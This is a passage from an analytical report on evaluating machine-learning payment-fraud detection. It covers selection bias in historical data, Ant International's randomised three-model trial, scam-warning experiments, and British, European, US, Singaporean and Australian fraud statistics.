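All the payments in the Coinbase sample had passed the company's existing checks. Nobody knows which of the refused payments were fraudulent, and most historical datasets have the same gap. This can make a worse system look like an improvement. Suppose a bank's old system blocks 300 of 1,000 frauds. Developers test a new model on the payments that went through and report that it catches 200 of the 700 frauds the old system missed. If the bank replaces the old system, and the new model catches only 50 of the 300 frauds the old one blocked, it stops 250 in total instead of 300, and losses rise.

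The Coinbase researchers measured how this gap affects a model that keeps learning while in use. Their replay hid the outcomes of payments that the new system would have blocked, so the system estimated them from similar payments it had allowed. When the researchers supplied the true outcomes instead, the system's lead in recall over the unretrained CatBoost model grew from 12.3 to 15.0 points, although the system also blocked slightly more payments.

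Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) points out that insurers establish fraud only in the claims they choose to investigate. A model that learns from those claims alone may never discover the frauds it overlooks. To find new kinds of fraud, an insurer has to investigate some claims that look innocent, which leaves less time for the suspicious ones. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues doubt that card investigators would accept this. They instead tried a standard statistical correction that reweights the investigated payments to look more like ordinary ones, but with it the model trained on verdicts found 26 compromised cards a day, down from 32.

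Labels that do arrive come late, and a test that ignores the delay overstates the model's performance. In the same study, a model with complete labels for the most recent week found 30 compromised cards a day, while a similar model with labels at least a week old found 25. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues write that most papers on card fraud assume prompt labels.

### Fraud from a simulator

Synthetic data avoid the problem of missing labels because the people who build the data decide which accounts are criminal. *Project Hertha* (2025) used synthetic data to study whether the operator of a payment system, which sees transfers between all banks, could help each bank find criminal accounts. No available real dataset could answer that question. The Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, ran the project with the Bank of England.

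The study generated a year of payments, 308 million in all, between 1.8 million accounts at eight fictional banks, and matched them to British statistics. It then added 2,000 money-laundering schemes of ten types. The models were trained on the first nine months, with three types of scheme left out of the training data, and tested on the last three months. Each system could flag 1% of accounts.

Banks working alone found 44% of the illicit accounts, and the payment system alone found 39%. When banks added the payment system's risk scores to their own models, they found 49%. The gain was larger for types of scheme the models had never seen, where the banks' share rose from 33% to 41%. Anomaly detection on the payment system's data found only 6%. The BIS Innovation Hub describes the overall improvement as "material, but small". Since about 1% of accounts were illicit and each system flagged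 1%, roughly half of the flagged accounts belonged to honest customers even in the best case.

The team based its invented launderers on published reports and expert advice, so the test measures how well models find schemes that experts can already describe. It also counts accounts rather than money. A scam victim gets nothing back if the bank identifies the receiving account after the money has moved on, although closing the account may protect other people.

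### From a ranking to a loss figure

A test on past payments can show a bank choosing its next model which candidate catches the most fraud on those payments within the same budget. Flaws that affect every model alike, such as an artificially high share of fraud in the data, often leave the ranking unchanged even when they distort the scores. The ranking is more reliable when the test covers a long period. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues compared their models on the same payments every day for months, and the gaps between the best model and the others were far larger than chance would explain.

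Estimating losses from that order requires knowing how criminals would have responded to the new model, which old records cannot show. In a replay, a criminal still makes a second and third payment even if the new model would have refused the first. *SR-Fraud* acknowledges that payments its system would have blocked stayed in the histories the system used to judge later payments. The researchers expect little distortion because Coinbase usually bars an account after confirming fraud, but a barred criminal can open another.

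The resulting error can understate or overstate the model's savings. A replay may count the last four of five frauds on a card as missed, even though refusing the first would have ended the attack. It may also count a large refused payment as a saving when the criminal would have learned to send smaller ones. A firm can see which happens only by letting the model act on live payments, as Ant International has done.

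## Randomised tests in live payment systems

In a randomised test, a firm randomly assigns live payments to two or more fraud-detection systems, lets each system act on its share, and compares the losses. Random assignment gives each group, or arm, nearly the same mix of customers, shops and criminals in the same weeks. Losses in the arm that keeps the old system are therefore a good estimate of the counterfactual, which is what another arm would have lost without its new system. If criminals obtain a large batch of stolen cards during the test, the fraud affects every arm.

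Some of the difference between the arms will still be due to chance. A test on ten million payments may contain only a few thousand frauds, and a handful of large thefts can make one system look worse than it is. The test also compares only systems that the firm is willing to run. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026), which tests a detector for coordinated attacks, points out that a firm cannot deliberately let a known attack through to collect control data. Firms therefore usually compare a new model with the one it might replace.

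### Ant International's three-way trial

The strongest test found for this report's question is Ant International's. From 8 June to 14 October 2026, Han and colleagues randomly assigned 30% of the platform's payments, about 28.2 million, to one of three models. The first was Ant's existing system, built on XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees. The second was a neural network designed for tables of data. The third was TRIDENT-Seq, Ant's new model, which learns first from unlabelled payment histories. All three had the same limit on interventions.

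| Model | Payments | Chargeback rate | Overall loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing XGBoost system | 9.06m | baseline | baseline |
| Neural network for tables | 10.56m | 13.2% lower | 18.2% lower |
| TRIDENT-Seq | 8.58m | 37.7% lower | 37.9% lower |

The chargeback rate is the value of chargebacks divided by the value of completed payments. The overall loss rate is financial losses, after adjustments for disputes, divided by the same value. Because the budgets were equal, TRIDENT-Seq's lower losses were not simply the result of intervening on more payments.

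Ant tested the models more carefully in its small-merchant business. For eight weeks the models only scored payments. The 0.5% of payments that TRIDENT-Seq scored highest included 29.79% of the fraudulent payments, compared with 16.52% for the neural network and 7.39% for the XGBoost system. From 3 August each model decided the interventions in its own arm of the test, and the chargeback rate in TRIDENT-Seq's arm was 28.3% lower than in the XGBoost system's (95% confidence interval 10.7% to 42.4%).

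The results of the two stages are broadly consistent. If each model had stopped exactly the frauds it ranked in its top 0.5%, TRIDENT-Seq would have let through about 70 of every 100 frauds and the XGBoost system about 93. That is a fall of 24%, close to the 28% fall in the chargeback rate that Ant recorded. The same calculation predicts a fall of 10% for the neural network, and Ant recorded 12.7%. The figures need not match exactly, because the calculation counts frauds while the chargeback rate counts money.

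Every live arm used machine learning, so the trial measured the gain from replacing one model with another. The scoring-only stage allows a rough comparison with having no model. If every intervention had ended the fraud for good, the XGBoost system would have cut the number of successful frauds at small merchants by about 7%, and TRIDENT-Seq by about 30%. Fraud at these merchants is hard to detect because 77% of the test payments came with no customer history. The figures also probably understate Ant's overall defences, because the company normally applies fixed rules and blacklists before any model scores a payment.

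The live results can also be used to check tests on past transactions. On older small-merchant payments, TRIDENT-Seq had a recall of 14.3% at the same budget, against 6.9% for an XGBoost model. TRIDENT-Seq led in both tests, but its lead was twofold on the older data and fourfold in live scoring.

### What the 38% measures

The money in these results belongs mostly to firms, because cardholders usually get refunds for unauthorised payments. Cardholders in the TRIDENT-Seq arm had fewer disputes to file, but Han and colleagues did not measure scams or net consumer loss, which probably changed very little.

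Han and colleagues report only relative changes. A 38% fall in losses could be from 10 cents per $100 of payments to about 6 cents, or from 1 cent to about 0.6, and outsiders can't tell which. The researchers monitored false declines during the trial but published no figures for them. All of them worked or interned at Ant, which was testing its own product.

The researchers counted only disputes reported by 25 October, 11 to 83 days after the small-merchant payments in the live stage, so they missed many that came later. In Ant's records for April and May, 64% of the chargebacks recorded by late October had come within 30 days of the payment, 85% within 60 days and 94% within 90. For payments made in the last month of the trial, perhaps a third or more of the chargebacks were still to come.

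Late disputes raise losses in every arm, so they change the comparison only if the models miss different kinds of fraud. The models may do so because the most recent training labels come disproportionately from frauds that victims notice quickly. If TRIDENT-Seq was especially good at catching those frauds, its lead would shrink as the slower disputes came in.

The arms also ended up unequal in size, although Ant had planned equal shares. The neural network received 23% more payments than TRIDENT-Seq because traffic shares shifted during load testing and the staged rollout. The results are rates, so unequal size alone doesn't bias them, but shares that change over time can. For example, if fraud were twice as common in July as in September, an arm that received a smaller proportion of its payments in July than the other arm would show a lower overall loss rate even if its model was no better.

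For small merchants, Han and colleagues checked the effect of uneven traffic by giving each day the same weight in every arm. TRIDENT-Seq's advantage fell only from 28.3% to 26.1%, so the uneven traffic made little difference there. The confidence interval for small merchants is wide because it rests on only ten calendar weeks of payments. Han and colleagues report neither this check nor a confidence interval for the headline results across all of Ant's businesses, so the margin of error for the 37.7% figure is unknown, although it draws on more payments.

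### When a refused criminal tries again

Ant assigned payments, not people, to the arms. A criminal whose payment one model refuses can try again, as one in Ant's records did twice within two minutes, and the next attempt may fall in a different arm or in the 70% of traffic outside the trial. Statisticians call this spillover, or interference. *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (2021), which deals with internet traffic, distinguishes two quantities that also apply here. The total treatment effect is the difference between the average outcome if every unit received the new system and the average if none did. Spillover is the change in the control arm caused by running the new system alongside it. A firm deciding whether to adopt a model needs to know the total treatment effect, but a simple comparison of arms can misestimate it when there is spillover.

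Spillover can make a model appear to reduce fraud when it prevents none. In a hypothetical test, 1,000 criminals each want one phone and keep trying until they get it. The old model refuses none of their payments, the new one refuses half, and each attempt is equally likely to go to either arm. All the criminals eventually succeed, about 667 in the old arm and 333 in the new one, so the firm would report that the new model halves fraud. If it used the new model for every payment, the criminals would still get 1,000 phones.

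Interference between the arms can also hide part of a real benefit. Suppose a thief plans five purchases on one card, and the new model refuses the second, which prompts the bank to cancel the card. Some of the three remaining purchases would have been assigned to the old arm, so losses there fall too, and the gap between the arms understates what the new model achieved. The new model may also affect the old one, since Ant regularly refits its XGBoost system. If the refit includes fraud from every arm, the test no longer compares the new model with the old system as it would have been on its own. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) studies this kind of contamination and notes earlier findings that the bias from interference can be as large as the effect itself.

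The true reduction at Ant could be well below 28% if most criminals keep trying after a refusal, or above it if refusals often end a whole series of thefts. The agreement between Ant's two stages does not show which is the case. In the phone example, the arms' losses differ by exactly the amount that the models' recall predicts, even though no theft was prevented.

*Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (2026) reviews the drawbacks of several ways to limit spillover. A firm can switch the whole platform back and forth between systems, but this works less well when behaviour carries over from one period to the next. It can also assign whole regions or clusters of connected users to each system, but this leaves fewer independent units to compare, so the estimate is less precise. For card fraud, assigning whole merchants looks promising because rapid retries in Ant's data usually stay at the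 same merchant. Assigning by card or device would work less well because thieves change both.

### Other live tests

*Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes another trial at Ant. The company retrained two of its production detectors with synthetic fraud sequences added to the real ones, then compared them with the originals on a segment of live payments for 30 days. When each detector flagged 2% of payments, recall rose from 40.7% to 43.9% for one and from 41.8% to 44.6% for the other. The retrained detectors found 393 more fraudulent payments, and the researchers valued the losses prevented at US$9,738.

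That comes to about $25 per payment, and to roughly three more frauds caught in every hundred. The researchers do not give the size of the arms, the total losses or a confidence interval, so readers can't calculate the saving as a share of losses or judge whether it could be due to chance. The figure also measures prevented fraud, and a criminal may get the money on the next attempt. Han and colleagues' loss rates are better evidence because they measure money actually lost.

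*Rethinking User Encoders* (2026) reports a 14-day test on a large payment platform. The researchers changed only how the platform summarised each customer's behaviour. The models that used these summaries and the rules for acting on scores were the same in both arms. The researchers credit the change with better fraud detection and more efficient operations.

The size of a gain depends on how much a firm changes. The TRIDENT-Seq trial replaced a whole scoring model, while these two tests kept the existing models and improved their training data or one of their inputs. Companies also choose which trials to publish, and they are unlikely to publish a test in which the new model made no difference. The published gains are therefore likely to be larger than the gain from an average upgrade.

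### Getting the customer to stop

When a model correctly flags a stolen card, the issuer can refuse the payment. In a scam, the account holder wants the payment to go through, so a bank that does not refuse it must persuade the customer to stop. Suppose a model flags 40% of the money in scam payments, and warnings stop a quarter of that money from being sent. The bank then prevents 10% of scam losses. Raising the model's recall to 50% would increase this to 12.5%, while warnings that stopped half the flagged money would increase it to 20%.

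Wen, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Mental States*, tested warnings on real payments at Alipay, the Chinese payment app. They first interviewed 17 people, aged 18 to 25, who had lost money to online fraud. Nine had seen a warning while paying. Most of the nine dismissed it as a general notice or a glitch, and two asked the scammer about it.

The researchers then wrote two new warnings meant to convince customers that the message was about the payment they were making. The first stated that the transaction was very likely fraudulent, that the other person might be using a fake identity, and that the money would be hard to recover. The second opened with "You may be scammed", named particular tricks, and told customers to check the order on the shopping platform first. For two months, when its system flagged a payment, Alipay showed randomly chosen users one of these warnings and everyone else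 its existing notice, headed "Beware of Fraud".

| Warning | Users | Fraud cases per 10,000 warnings | Safe payments completed per 10,000 warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing notice | about 4m | 24 | 9,458 |
| "Very likely fraudulent" | 43,015 | 13 | 9,036 |
| "You may be scammed" | 153,470 | 17 | 9,086 |

By these rates, the new warnings cut fraud cases by 46% and 29%. Wen and colleagues report larger improvements of 62.3% and 45.8%, which do not match their own rates. Even the lower figures are large for a change of wording, and the differences are too big to be due to chance. There were about 56 fraud cases with the first new warning, compared with about 103 expected with the existing notice.

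The warnings also stopped safe payments. For each fraud case prevented, the first warning stopped nearly 40 safe payments and the second stopped more than 50. Some of those customers may have paid later or in another way, and some of the abandoned payments may have been scams that nobody recognised. The fraud count leaves out victims who never reported the scam and those who switched from Alipay to another service to pay. It also measures the number of cases, not the money lost. Every group saw a warning, so the test cannot show how much fraud the existing notice prevented.

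A bank cannot get those numbers from its own totals. Over two months, National Australia Bank (NAB) customers abandoned A$48.5 million of payments after seeing an alert, according to the bank's *Scam warnings drive almost $50million in abandoned payments* (2025). If NAB's customers are like Alipay's, many of those payments were legitimate, and customers would have abandoned some of them without the alert. NAB could separate the scams the alert prevented from the other abandoned payments by withholding the alert from a small random group of customers, or by showing them an older version.

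Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca (2023), in *Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era*, studied what customers can do once a warning appears. They built a mock banking app and gave 8,958 British adults three payments to consider: an invoice for a new kitchen, a laptop from an online seller, and an overdue tax bill. One of the three was fraudulent, and participants earned money for avoiding it and making the legitimate payments. The researchers randomly varied the app, so that some versions showed warnings only on payments that a risk check had flagged, and some added prominent buttons to cancel the payment or save it for later.

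| App version | Made the fraudulent payment | Legitimate payments made |
|---|---|---|
| Standard app | 22% | 57% |
| Warnings on risky payments only | no significant change | 65% |
| Cancel and postpone buttons | 10% | 43% |
| Both | 4% | 50% |

Targeting the warnings led fewer people to abandon legitimate payments but did not reduce fraud on its own. Most of the reduction in fraud came from the buttons. Messages about how much the customer could lose had a much weaker effect, cutting fraudulent payments by 18%, and that effect disappeared when the fraudulent payment came third in the sequence. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Using behavioural economics to understand and prevent APP fraud* also favours prominent prompts aimed at higher-risk payments.

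Akesson and colleagues also varied the accuracy of the risk check. Only the less accurate version ever flagged legitimate payments. With the more accurate version, the share of legitimate payments that people made was about three percentage points higher, but there was no significant effect on fraud. This is limited evidence against better detection, because the less accurate version's errors were false alarms, not missed frauds. The result does suggest that false alarms did not quickly teach people to ignore warnings, though the test covered only three payments in one sitting.

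The experiment probably overstates how well the buttons would work in a real scam. Participants knew some payments might be fraudulent, and nobody was on the phone telling them to hurry. They were suspicious enough to turn down 43% of legitimate payments even in the standard app. Akesson and colleagues chose a simulation partly because they thought a live trial might need many millions of payments. Alipay got a clear result with fewer than 200,000 users seeing the new warnings, and millions more for comparison, because it tested only payments that its system had already flagged.

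### Delays and human review

Unlike a warning, a delay gives the victim time to think and removes the urgency that scammers rely on. Li and Meng (2023), in *How to Combat Cyber Scams?*, registered a trial of delays with a large Chinese payment platform. They planned to randomly assign about 150,000 people to five treatments: a standard warning, a personalised one, a voice warning from an AI agent, a 15-minute wait, or a block that the customer could lift by confirming a series of details. The outcomes were whether the payment went through, whether the customer later complained of fraud, and how much money was involved. The trial was due to run for six days in August 2023, and no results appear to have been published.

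Even a completed trial of that size might have missed a modest benefit. With about 30,000 people per treatment and a fraud rate like that under Alipay's existing warning, each group would have had around 70 fraud cases, enough to detect a halving of fraud but not a fall of a fifth. Li and Meng also planned to include people whose payments had not raised any alarm, which would have reduced the number of cases further. The design was also weak against scams, because customers could skip the wait by proving their identity and passing a manual review. Scam victims can easily prove their identity, since they are the real account holders.

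Manual review also takes time, and an instant payment leaves in seconds unless the bank holds it. *PixSim* (2026) simulates this problem for a fast-payment system with a limited number of analysts. With one version of the fraud model, losses ranged from about 15% to about 45% of the victims' money, depending on the policy for turning its scores into blocks and alerts. Blocking payments that scored above a threshold worked best. Switching to a version trained on different inputs changed losses by at most four percentage points under any given policy. Because the criminals and analysts are simulated, the percentages are not forecasts for a real bank. The results suggest that a bank with too few analysts may gain more from changing how it acts on its scores than from buying a better model. A live trial could test this by randomly assigning flagged payments to automatic refusal or to an analyst.

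## National fraud statistics

A live trial measures fraud only at the firm that runs it. National statistics add up losses across many firms, so they also count what a criminal blocked by one firm steals through another in the same country. If machine learning has cut fraud losses on a large scale, these totals should reflect it. However, they also reflect everything else that affects fraud, such as new police powers and the growth of online shopping.

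### Ten years of British card fraud

The best national evidence for detection comes from British data on card fraud, because UK Finance publishes both the value that banks stopped and the value that criminals took. The share stopped is the first value divided by the sum of the two.

| Year | Prevented | Gross loss | Share stopped | Cards defrauded | Average loss per card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
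| 2016 | £986.0m | £618.1m | 61% | 1.82m | £339 |
| 2018 | £1,126.4m | £671.4m | 63% | 2.62m | £256 |
| 2021 | £966.6m | £524.5m | 65% | 2.82m | £186 |
| 2023 | £1,021.6m | £551.3m | 65% | 2.69m | £205 |
| 2024 | £1,190.6m | £592.5m | 67% | 3.41m | £174 |
| 2025 | £1,333.3m | £594.9m | 69% | 3.78m | £158 |

Losses fell by only 4% over the period, but people spent much more on their cards. UK Finance's ratio of fraud to turnover fell by 32%, from 8.4p for every £100 of card spending in 2016 to 5.7p in 2025. Together with the losses, these rates imply that spending grew by about 42%, to just over £1 trillion. At least one of the rates for 2018 and 2019 is probably wrong, because they would mean that spending rose by 41% in one year and fell by 23% in the next.

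Two things can lower the fraud rate. Criminals can attempt less fraud for each pound that people spend, or banks can stop more of it:

fraud rate = attempted fraud per £100 spent × share not stopped

Attempted fraud fell from 21.8p to 18.5p per £100, and the share of it that banks failed to stop fell from 38.5% to 30.9%. Better prevention therefore accounts for somewhat more than half of the fall in the fraud rate.

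If banks had stopped only 61% of attempted card fraud in 2025, as in 2016, and criminals had attempted the same amount, losses would have been £743 million, £148 million more than they were. That is a reasonable first estimate of what a decade of better prevention is worth each year, mostly to the banks and shops that pay for card fraud. It assumes that the prevented total measures the same thing in both years. Repeated attempts at the same money inflate that total, and they may have become more common as criminals automated their attacks. If they added an extra £384 million to the 2025 total, or 29% of it, banks would be no better at stopping card fraud than they were in 2016.

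Machine learning is also only one of the things that stop card fraud, and UK Finance does not separate the payments that a model stopped from those that a fixed rule or a one-time passcode stopped. Over the period, losses on counterfeit cards fell by £32 million and losses on all other card fraud rose by £9 million, so total card losses fell by £23 million. UK Finance attributes the long decline in counterfeiting to chips, which Britain adopted first and other countries later, leaving criminals fewer places to use a copied magnetic stripe. Fraud on British cards used abroad fell by a quarter, while fraud on cards used within the UK rose from £417.9 million to £445.1 million.

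The number of defrauded cards doubled while the average loss per card fell by more than half. Faster detection would produce this pattern, because a bank that spots the first bad purchase can block the card before the second. If the average loss had stayed at its 2016 level, losses in 2025 would have been about £1.28 billion, more than twice the actual figure. But criminals who kept their purchases small to avoid attention would produce the same pattern, and UK Finance credits passcodes with lowering the average loss. Almost two million more cards a year are now defrauded, which inconveniences their owners even after a refund.

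### Is prevention outpacing fraud?

BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, which sell fraud-detection software, wrote in a foreword to UK Finance's report that "prevented losses are outpacing criminal gains". Taken literally, this was true in 2025. Banks prevented £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud, £171 million more than the year before, while the total criminals took, including through scams, rose by £52 million.

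However, the prevented total, unlike the total stolen, leaves out scams, for which UK Finance publishes no prevention figure. Scam losses were £92 million higher than in 2024, while unauthorised fraud losses were £41 million lower, so scams accounted for all the growth in the total stolen.

The comparison also depends on the starting year. Banks prevented £1.83 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2019, more than in 2025, because the 2019 total included £551 million of cheque fraud. In 2023 they stopped only £12 million of cheque fraud. Across cards, cheques and remote banking, banks stopped 69% of unauthorised fraud in 2019, 62% in 2022 and 70% in 2025. The improvement on cards is steadier.

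UK banks prevented £810.5 million of unauthorised fraud in the first half of 2026, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). That was about 7% less than the £870 million reported for the same months of 2025 in *Over 600 million stolen by fraudsters in first half of 2025*, from the industry's public-awareness campaign, Take Five. Total losses rose by 8% over the same period.

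That fall in prevention was probably good news for cardholders and bank customers. The number of unauthorised cases dropped by 17% and unauthorised losses by 2%. Banks still stopped about 70% of attempts by value, and prevented less because criminals attempted less. Remote banking fraud, in which a criminal breaks into an account online, by phone or through an app, followed the same pattern in 2025, with prevented fraud falling by 10% and losses by 27%. Because prevention fell more slowly than losses, remote banking passes a test of whether prevention outpaces losses over a single year. It looks like a failure if judged by the prevented total, but neither test measures how much money customers and banks kept.

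BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin also wrote that fraudsters must "work harder for past results", and card fraud figures support this. In 2025 criminals defrauded 11% more cards than the year before but stole almost the same amount. But if software tests the cards and places the orders, the additional fraud may take criminals little extra effort.

### Two kinds of scam, moving in opposite directions

Losses from APP fraud rose 19% in 2025 to £576.4 million, just below the 2021 peak of £583.2 million. UK Finance divides these scams into malicious redirection and malicious payee fraud. In malicious redirection, the victim means to pay a genuine person or organisation, but the criminal diverts the money. This group includes fake solicitors' invoices, fraudulent orders from a "chief executive" and calls from someone posing as the police or the victim's bank. In malicious payee fraud, the money reaches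 the person the victim meant to pay, but that person is a criminal. This group consists of purchase, investment, romance and advance-fee scams. In an advance-fee scam, the victim pays a fee or deposit to obtain a larger sum or valuable goods that never arrive.

| Gross losses | 2020 | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redirected payments | £220m | £284m | £198m | £160m | £139m |
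| Fraudulent payees | £200m | £299m | £262m | £324m | £437m |
| All scams | £421m | £583m | £460m | £484m | £576m |

Redirection scams have halved since 2021. In 2025, losses to three of the four types of redirection scam were the lowest in the series, which began in 2020. Losses to the fourth type, fraud by fake chief executives, were the lowest since 2020. Losses to fraudulent payees rose by 35% in 2025, and all four types of this fraud reached record highs. Investment scams accounted for £221.5 million of these losses, up 40%.

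The difference comes partly from the information a bank has when the customer sends a payment. Suppose a home buyer receives a fake email with new bank details for their solicitor. The buyer enters the solicitor's name, but the account belongs to somebody else. Confirmation of Payee, a check run by British banks, compares the name with the account and warns the buyer of the mismatch. The payment is also large, and the receiving account may have no history of handling house deposits.

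Suppose the same person sees a cheap van advertised online and pays the seller a deposit. The seller gives the correct name for the account, so the check finds no mismatch. The amount is typical of a deposit on a second-hand van. The payment becomes a fraud only when the van fails to arrive, and the payment details don't show that.

The amounts also make scoring harder. Based on UK Finance's totals, the average payment to a fraudulent payee in 2025 was about £940, compared with about £2,550 for a redirected payment. Romance scams averaged 9.7 payments per case, at roughly £640 each, so a victim's earlier payments may make the next one look normal. Investment scam payments are larger, averaging nearly £3,900, although the first ones are often small.

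A model may do better by examining the receiving account. If 20 strangers have sent deposits to the same van seller in a week, the pattern is suspicious even though each payment looks ordinary. By then the first few victims have lost their money, unless the bank can freeze the account in time. In the Bank of England's simulated payment system, models used connections of this sort to detect criminal accounts across banks, but made only modest gains.

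BioCatch recorded a 62% rise in scam attempts across nine British financial institutions in 2025. If attempts rose that fast nationally while losses rose by 19%, the average attempt brought in about 27% less money, a large improvement. But BioCatch can count only the attempts it recognises. If its software improved during the year, or the banks began to flag more kinds of payment, the count would rise even if scammers made no more attempts.

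Delays in recording scams also make these trends harder to interpret. UK Finance records a scam only when the bank confirms it, so some of the losses in the 2025 figures may date from before banks installed their current models. UK Finance doubts that the delay explains the whole increase, and losses kept rising in 2026. According to Business Quarter, scam losses in the first half of the year were £316 million, 22% higher than a year earlier, and the number of cases rose by 25%.

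Banks returned £205.7 million, or 65% of the stolen money, which left victims about £110 million short over six months, compared with £222 million in the whole of 2025. Victims' net losses therefore continued at about the same rate even though scammers were taking more, because banks refunded a larger share. Both gross and net losses are needed to show that the crime grew without leaving consumers worse off overall.

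### Rates and reports in Europe and the United States

The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank report that payment fraud in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) totalled €4.2 billion in 2024, up from €3.5 billion in 2023 and €3.4 billion in 2022 (EBA, 2025). They describe the fraud rate as stable at around 0.002% of the value of all payments.

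Fraud can rise 20% while the reported rate stays the same, partly because the rate is rounded to one significant digit. An increase of about a fifth, from 0.0018% to 0.0022%, would still round to 0.002%. At that rate, €4.2 billion of fraud implies about €210 trillion of payments, more than ten times the EU's annual economic output. Most of that must be money that businesses and financial firms send one another, so a household can learn almost nothing about its own risk from the rate. The UK's card fraud rate is nearly 30 times as high, but only because it is calculated as a share of card spending alone.

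The value of fraud also differs from the losses that remain after banks recover some of the money. The EBA reports 2024 losses of €2.2 billion on credit transfers, up 16%, and €1.329 billion on cards issued in the area, up 29%. It says customers bore about 85% of the losses on credit transfers, mainly because scammers had tricked them into paying. That would be nearly €1.9 billion. However, the EBA may have used "losses" to mean the value of fraudulent payments. The two loss figures add up to €3.5 billion, and the rest of the €4.2 billion value of fraud is a plausible amount for cash withdrawals, direct debits and electronic money. If so, customers lost somewhat less than €1.9 billion because banks recovered part of the money.

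Even if the 85% figure is only approximate, it matters more for consumers than the headline total. British banks refund most scam losses and European banks do not, so when a bank stops a scam, customers avoid a larger share of the loss in Europe than in the UK.

The most prominent US series consists of consumer complaints. *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), testimony to Congress by the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, puts the losses that people reported in 2025 at $15.9 billion, up from just over $12 billion in 2024 and more than $10 billion in 2023. The total has risen by nearly 430% since 2020, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that better detection is bringing fraud down.

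Unlike the British series, this one covers all kinds of consumer fraud, not only payment fraud, and relies on the losses victims report. Nearly 180 organisations contribute reports, and Apple, LinkedIn and the payment service Zelle direct their users to the FTC's reporting page. When another large company adds such a link, the total can rise even if fraud does not. The total also omits losses by the many victims who never complain. Allowing for them, the FTC estimates that fraud cost consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024.

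More reporting is unlikely to explain the whole increase in losses, because reports rose about 15% in 2025, from 2.6 million to 3 million, while reported losses rose roughly 30%. The FTC attributes the long-run growth largely to people who lose $100,000 or more. Investment scams accounted for $7.9 billion, about half of the 2025 total. Victims most often reported paying by credit card, but they lost the most money through bank payments, followed by cryptocurrency. Fraud detection has been used longest on cards, and most of the money is now lost through other payment methods.

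### Two countries where losses fell

Singapore had one of the clearest recent falls in scam losses. The Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025* reports that losses fell 17.9%, from S$1,112.4 million in 2024 to S$913.1 million in 2025, while the number of cases fell 27.6%. The force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* reports a further fall in losses, also of 17.9%, to S$410.6 million in the first half of 2026.

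Losses fell from an exceptionally high level, and the 2025 total was still 40% above that of 2023. They had been between S$630 million and S$661 million in each year from 2021 to 2023. The police found that victims made the transfers themselves in more than four-fifths of the 2025 cases. Banks find this kind of fraud the hardest to detect.

Singapore did far more than improve its banks' models. The measures in the police briefs include:

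| Measure | Start or period | Scale that the police report |
|---|---|---|
| Codes of practice for Meta, Telegram, WeChat and Carousell | June 2024 | 36.5% fewer scam cases through these services in 2025 |
| Orders to freeze the banking of victims who still believe the scammer | July 2025 | 12 orders by February 2026 |
| Limits on banking and phone lines for people who help scammers | October 2025 | 550 people who lent bank accounts, 801 who supplied SIM cards |
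| Caning for scammers | 30 December 2025 | 1 to 3 strokes in sentences so far |
| Blocking of suspected scam calls | 2025 | over 260 million calls |
| Disconnection of phone lines linked to scams | 2025 | over 105,000 lines |
| Cap of ten monthly-contract SIM cards per person | February 2026 | all phone companies |
| Machine learning on the national digital identity system | 2025 | over 4,600 fraudulent financial accounts closed |

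Banks also stopped sending passcodes by text message to many customers and slowed large withdrawals. The police explicitly describe only one of these measures, the identity-system upgrade, as machine learning, although the banks' own fraud checks and the government's scans for scam websites may well use it too.

Caning began on 30 December 2025, so it cannot explain that year's fall in cases, except perhaps through publicity before the law took effect. Freezing orders cannot explain the fall of about a quarter in the first half of 2025, because they did not yet exist. The codes of practice fit the timing better, and cases through the services they cover fell faster than cases overall. The Singapore Police Force writes that "multiple factors contribute to the improving scam situation" but does not estimate how much any of them contributed.

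A few large thefts can also move Singapore's total. In 2025 the median victim lost S$1,644, but the average loss was about S$24,500 because about 5% of cases involved losses of at least S$100,000. Losses to fraudulent business emails fell by 60% in 2025, then nearly tripled in the first half of 2026, from S$19.5 million to S$57.3 million. There were only 262 reported cases of this type. Changes in the quality of detection could not plausibly explain such large swings in both directions within 18 months.

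Australia had an even larger fall, followed by a rise. The National Anti-Scam Centre's *Targeting scams* (2026) reports combined losses of A$3.1 billion in 2022, A$2.7 billion in 2023 and A$2.03 billion in 2024, a drop of about a third in two years. In 2025 they rose by 7.8% to A$2.18 billion. In 2024, when national losses fell by about a quarter, Commonwealth Bank said its customers' scam losses had halved.

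The Australian total combines reports from five sources: a consumer hotline, a cybercrime reporting service, the financial regulator, an identity-theft charity and an exchange that collects reports from banks. Because a victim may report to several of them, the centre subtracts an estimate of the overlap, which was A$438 million in 2025. The centre also warns against comparing the bank figures for 2024 and 2025 too closely, since the exchange stopped disclosing which banks its data covered. The regulator's figure rose 44.5%, partly because it simplified its form and many overseas victims reported a single scheme.

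The rise is probably real despite these problems, because losses rose in all five sources. However, investment scam losses fell by 11% in Australia and rose by 40% in the UK. Payment redirection losses rose by 9% in Australia, where banks were still introducing name checks in 2025, and continued to fall in the UK, where banks already had them. This difference is consistent with name checks reducing losses, but one year is too short to attribute it to them.

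Australia, like Singapore, introduced many measures at once. Phone companies blocked 492.7 million scam calls and 153.5 million scam texts in 2025, the government had thousands of fake websites removed, and the financial intelligence agency imposed a A$5,000 limit on cryptocurrency cash machines. Reports of scams that began with a phone call were 73.7% below their 2021 level. If a scam never reaches its victim, there is no payment for a bank to score, so a country's losses can fall without any improvement in its banks' models.

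### Totals that change after publication

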